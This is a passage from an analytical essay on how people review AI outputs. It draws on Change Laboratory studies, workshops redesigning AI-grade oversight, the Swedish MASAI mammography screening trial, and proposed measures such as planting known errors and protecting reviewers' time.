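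The people IPIC selects are poorly placed to find out whether review has failed, because the Home Office does not tell them how the tool used their information. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still described IPIC as opaque in October 2026. The Home Office checks a random sample of the tool's data and rules every year, but this does not test the caseworkers. To test them, it could ask experienced staff to decide a sample of accepted cases again without seeing IPIC's recommendations.

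## Changing time, roles and rules in working organizations

Activity theory predicts that reviewers will catch more errors once an organization removes a conflict from their work, and that reminders will do little while the conflict remains. Testing this means changing a real workplace. Activity theorists have a method for doing that, called the Change Laboratory. Engeström and Sannino (2013) date it to 1996 in *Methodological Foundations and Future Challenges of the Change Laboratory*.

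A Change Laboratory is a series of meetings in which staff work out a new way of doing their jobs. It usually goes like this:

1. Researchers collect recordings or other evidence of ordinary work, especially cases that went wrong, and show them to the staff. They call this material "mirror data".
2. The staff question how they work now.
3. They trace how the arrangement came about and look for the contradictions behind the trouble, using tools such as the activity system triangle.
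4. They design a new arrangement, criticize it and revise it.
5. They try it at work, and the researchers follow what happens.

The researchers bring the evidence and concepts but leave the solution to the staff. In *Expansive Learning at Work*, Engeström (2001) argues that in a major reorganization nobody yet knows the right way to work, so people have to learn it while they invent it. He adds that staff typically reject a fixed assignment from management.

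This is a reasonable way to run a project, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can't predict the effect of a change that nobody has designed yet. The researcher can still choose the measure in advance. For example, a clinic could test how many errors its doctors catch, once before the first meeting and again some months after the last, whatever they decide to change in between.

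### Children's health care in Helsinki

Engeström's project dealt with children who had long-term illnesses, such as asthma and severe allergies, and who moved between hospitals and local health centers without anyone overseeing their care. One three-year-old, Simon, made 29 visits to four places in 1997. The Helsinki area also used a lot of expensive hospital care, and politicians wanted health centers to do more of the work.

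The Children's Hospital hosted the project and Engeström's group ran it, using a version of the method that brings several organizations together. About 60 doctors, nurses, managers and other staff met for ten three-hour sessions, the last in February 1998. Hospital staff sat on one side of the room and health center staff on the other. The researchers showed videos of patients' visits at the front, and some parents came in person.

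The first case involved a boy with asthma symptoms whose hospital care had begun in August. By mid-November, his doctor at the health center had heard nothing about it. "Nobody has ever asked me, 'Would you take this patient for follow-up?'" she said in a recorded interview. Most of the hospital staff insisted that they sent such records and that the health center must have lost them. The health center staff replied that the hospital often sent nothing. Toward the end of the session, the hospital's head physician conceded that they would have to find out whether the hospital had sent the record.

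The head physician had arrived with a solution, "critical pathways", a standard sequence of procedures for each disease. In the seventh session, the doctor designing the allergy pathway admitted that a child with several illnesses would belong to several pathways at once. Engeström interprets this as a contradiction between the tools and the object. The hospital's pathways each covered one disease, while the health centers planned around the "care relationship", which followed a patient over the long term but covered only care inside the health center. Neither tool suited the growing number of children who had several illnesses and moved between the hospital and the health centers.

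The staff rejected one proposal that is especially relevant to AI review. In the fourth session, a small group suggested a one-month trial in which the outpatient clinic would send written feedback after every visit. Others objected to the extra work, and the head physician feared that the important information would get lost in the paper. The proposal would have required the same effort for every case, as would a rule to check every line of every draft.

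The group came back with a more selective proposal, which became the "care agreement". If a child came to the hospital more than once, a hospital doctor and nurse would draft a plan for who would do what. The family and the child's other doctors could ask to negotiate it. The health center doctor would coordinate the child's care, and everyone in the agreement would automatically get a copy of the record after an unplanned visit or a change of diagnosis or plan.

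Staff began to use care agreements in May 1998, but the results Engeström reports are from the meetings. He counted how often people mentioned critical pathways, care responsibility negotiation and care agreements in each session. The counts show that a new idea came up more often as the sessions went on, though some participants still argued for critical pathways in the last one. They don't show whether fewer records went astray or whether children like Simon made fewer visits. The project also had no comparison group.

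Other factors could also explain the outcome. Sixty people attending ten three-hour sessions could put in up to 1,800 hours, and they might have solved the problem without the concept of a contradiction. Having mothers in the room also made it awkward to do nothing, as we would expect from the incentive account. And the plan gave the health centers more responsibility, which the politicians already wanted. The head nurse who presented the plan said it would mean additional work, but Engeström mentions no extra hours for anyone. If Warmington is right about conflicts over labor, the plan would run into trouble over this additional work.

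A fairly simple count would have made the project a much better test. The researchers could have recorded how many health center doctors received the hospital's plan within two weeks, before and after May 1998, and compared the change with that in a district without care agreements.

### Change Laboratories about AI

At least two Change Laboratories have dealt with AI, one at English-teaching companies and one at a company that designs workplace training. Neither involved clinical, legal or moderation review.

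Song (2025), in *Co-creating blended teaching activities using AI in TESOL contexts*, describes a pilot in teaching English to speakers of other languages (TESOL), with one tutor and six teachers from two online companies in China. Song ran four online workshops in 2024, two in Mandarin and two in English, so each teacher attended only two. Because privacy rules did not allow recordings of lessons, Song used students' complaints from social media and an interview with the tutor as mirror data.

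This removed much of what makes the method distinctive. The Helsinki cleaners noticed their own odd habits by watching themselves on film, whereas these teachers read what dissatisfied customers had written. The pilot also stopped once the teachers had proposed solutions, so it can't show whether the solutions worked. It did suit Song's main aim, which was to learn how to run a larger project with people from different countries.

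CommLab India's *From AI Adoption to AI Transformation* is the training company's own account of a two-day workshop with Lancaster University. Brett Bligh, a Lancaster researcher who has written about the workshop's method with Michelle Flood, facilitated it. Staff examined their recent projects, including review delays and quality problems, then designed new workflows around the AI model Claude. They assigned Claude tasks such as drafting and checking consistency, and kept final approval for people. They also chose possible pilot projects and ways to measure success, but the account contains no results.

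Its list of contradictions includes "Speed vs. Quality" and "Efficiency vs. Learning Strategy". Almost any company could write that list without looking at its own work, and Engeström distinguishes contradictions from ordinary problems and conflicts. A second article by CommLab India gives a more specific example, in which AI speeds up production and review capacity becomes the bottleneck. A researcher could check this by counting the drafts that arrive each week and the hours reviewers have for them.

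### Redesigning the job of overseeing a grader

Researchers who did not use activity theory have also asked reviewers to redesign their own work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 students and researchers in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grades and then sketched a better interface. All of them had grading experience. They worked in four groups of three, and each group met twice for two hours.

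Each person had 20 minutes to check the grades on 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They soon decided this was impossible, and many found it frustrating. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI, but the layout looked like an ordinary exam, and the psychologist "reverted to old habits of grading exams".

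That remark illustrates a tertiary contradiction, between old and new forms of the work. Like the cleaners, these graders brought a routine from elsewhere and did more than the new job required. Activity theory would have predicted this better than an account based on inattention, since the graders were trying to attend to everything.

They then looked for ways to check less. Some chose to check answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. One looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and found the work more satisfying than the others in the group did. Another looked for marks the AI had given too generously, and felt bad about taking them away. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

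The groups built these preferences into their paper prototypes. All four added ways to sort or group the answers. Two left out the button for accepting each grade and had a single button to finish the whole task, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to regrade everything. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers with other tutors, and another added a penguin that danced when a student did well.

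Faas and colleagues connect these ideas to SMART, a model of good work that covers stimulation, mastery, autonomy, relationships and tolerable demands. They derive 12 design considerations and warn that some may conflict. For example, a chatbot that feels like a colleague might make the reviewer less lonely but more biased toward the AI.

The workshops show what reviewers want, which may differ from what helps them catch errors. Everyone used the same conventional materials before designing something else, so the workshops did not compare interfaces. Removing the accept button is the riskiest idea, because an unread grade would then take effect without anyone's approval. Still, the record would be more accurate than one full of approvals for answers that nobody read.

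Selective checking depends on how well the reviewer chooses which answers to check. Suppose 8 of the 82 grades are wrong, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each answer catches 90% of the errors in the answers checked. The reviewer can check 20 answers in 20 minutes.

| How the reviewer chooses 20 answers | Errors among them | Errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.0 | 1.8 |
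| The AI's least certain grades, if most errors are there | 6 | 5.4 |
| The AI's least certain grades, if it is usually confident when wrong | 1 | 0.9 |

Sorting by the AI's confidence can therefore triple or halve the number of errors the same reviewer catches in the same amount of time. An organization needs to know which kind of AI it has before it uses the software to select what people check.

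### One radiologist or two

A large Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested selective checking in a working cancer-screening program. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. Lund University reports that the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

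*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. For every 1,000 women, that is about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to reading by two radiologists without AI.

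| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. So they met their goal but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

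The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later as interval cancers. Because so many women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light during the follow-up. Finding a dangerous cancer early is valuable, but some of these might never have harmed anyone.

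This is the best evidence so far that an organization can change who checks what, save a great deal of work and keep the quality of the result. It is much weaker evidence about how people review AI. Gommers and colleagues counted the cancers that radiologists and the AI found together, not the share of the AI's errors that radiologists caught. When the AI gave a low score to a woman with cancer, the only safeguard was a single radiologist, and the combined figures don't show how often that radiologist found the cancer.

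The attention account gives reason to worry about those cases. In a Norwegian study of the AI version that MASAI used, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that share held in Sweden, screening found a cancer in about one in 18 examinations with two readers and about one in 1,100 with a single reader. People tend to miss very rare targets, so a radiologist who reads a long run of low-scoring mammograms could well become less careful. A trial could test this by secretly adding old mammograms with known cancers to the low-scoring group.

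In activity theory's terms, the rule that two radiologists read every mammogram conflicted with the number of radiologists available, and MASAI changed the rule instead of relying on faster reading. But the trial also gave radiologists a new tool, so its results can't separate the effect of the new division of labor from the effect of better information. Duke's Sepsis Watch has the same problem because the hospital changed the model and the procedure together.

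Two other trials in the 2026 review suggest that the tool accounts for much of the result. In South Korea, where one radiologist already read each mammogram and kept that role, the AI-STREAM study found that AI support raised the detection rate from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women without significantly changing the number of women called back. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, within the trial's margin, and so did the AI alone. A good result for the pair is therefore poor evidence that the person is checking the machine well. The human reader may still be necessary, because detection counts leave out the false alarms that a radiologist might prevent.

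Incentives and ordinary economics also explain MASAI's design more simply than activity theory does. A second reading costs about the same for every mammogram, but it is worth far more in a group where one mammogram in 18 contains a cancer than in a group where one in 1,100 does. To isolate the effect of the division of labor, a trial would need a third group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's marks visible.

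Lebovitz and colleagues saw radiologists in the breast imaging department at Urbanside disregard the AI's marks, and when they did, the tool had no effect. The MASAI trial also suggests a way around this problem. The AI's score determined how many people read each mammogram, so the AI would have affected the work even if radiologists had ignored every mark.

### Smaller changes and how to measure them

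A hospital can also change review by removing useless alerts, planting errors, monitoring unedited notes, asking reviewers for reasons or protecting time for checking. None of these requires a long series of meetings or a new screening program. However, the obvious measure of each could improve while review stays the same.

Removing low-value drug alerts will usually lower the override rate even if doctors are no more attentive. Suppose doctors receive 1,000 alerts, of which 80 matter. They heed 60 of those 80 and 70 of the other 920, so they override 87%. The hospital then removes 600 of the alerts that don't matter.

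| | Before | After, with no change in doctors' habits |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 400 |
| Important alerts heeded | 60 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Other alerts heeded | 70 of 920 | 24 of 320 |
| Override rate | 87% | 79% |

A manager could present that eight-point fall as a success, although the doctors still miss 20 important warnings. A better measure is how many of the 80 important warnings they heed. If that number rose to 70, review would have improved, but all the main explanations would predict the improvement. With fewer false alarms, doctors have more attention left, alerts are more worth reading because 20% of them matter instead of 8%, and reading them conflicts less with treating patients.

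Planting known errors measures detection directly. Airports already do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to x-rays of passengers' bags. In a clinic, the software would have to remove a planted error as soon as the doctor signed the note, before anyone could act on it. If a doctor checks 24 notes a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, the doctor would see about 60 planted errors in a working year of 250 days. A doctor who caught half of them would get a score accurate to within about 13 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank individual doctors but good enough to compare large departments.

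Planting errors also changes the checking it is meant to measure, because it makes errors more common and reminds reviewers that they are being tested. Under the attention account, this alone should improve checking. So if a clinic wanted to compare doctors who are told that their corrections mattered with doctors who aren't, it would have to plant the same number of errors for both groups.

Monitoring unedited notes is cheaper but much easier to evade. A doctor who knows the hospital counts them can avoid detection by changing one word in each draft. The incentive account predicts that the number of unedited notes would fall almost at once. Unless the hospital also measured errors, it could mistake that fall for better checking.

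Asking reviewers for a reason when they approve an output, not only when they reject it, would remove one way in which approval is easier. The UK Home Office could try this with its immigration tool, which asks caseworkers for a reason only when they reject a recommendation. Half of the caseworkers could use a form that asks for a reason either way, while experienced staff decided a sample of both groups' cases again without seeing the tool's advice. The acceptance rate would probably fall, but the change would be worth keeping only if the caseworkers' decisions also moved closer to those of the experienced staff. If caseworkers had no more time than before, activity theory would lead us to expect them to start using a stock reason for approval within weeks.

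Giving doctors protected time is the most direct test of the conflict in the invented clinic, where they have 20 minutes to do 72 minutes of checking. Half of the doctors could have the full 72 minutes for three months while the others kept the old schedule, and then the groups could swap. Because every doctor would work under both schedules, differences in how careful they are would matter less. The clinic would need to keep managers from filling the added time with patients and to record how much of it doctors spent checking.
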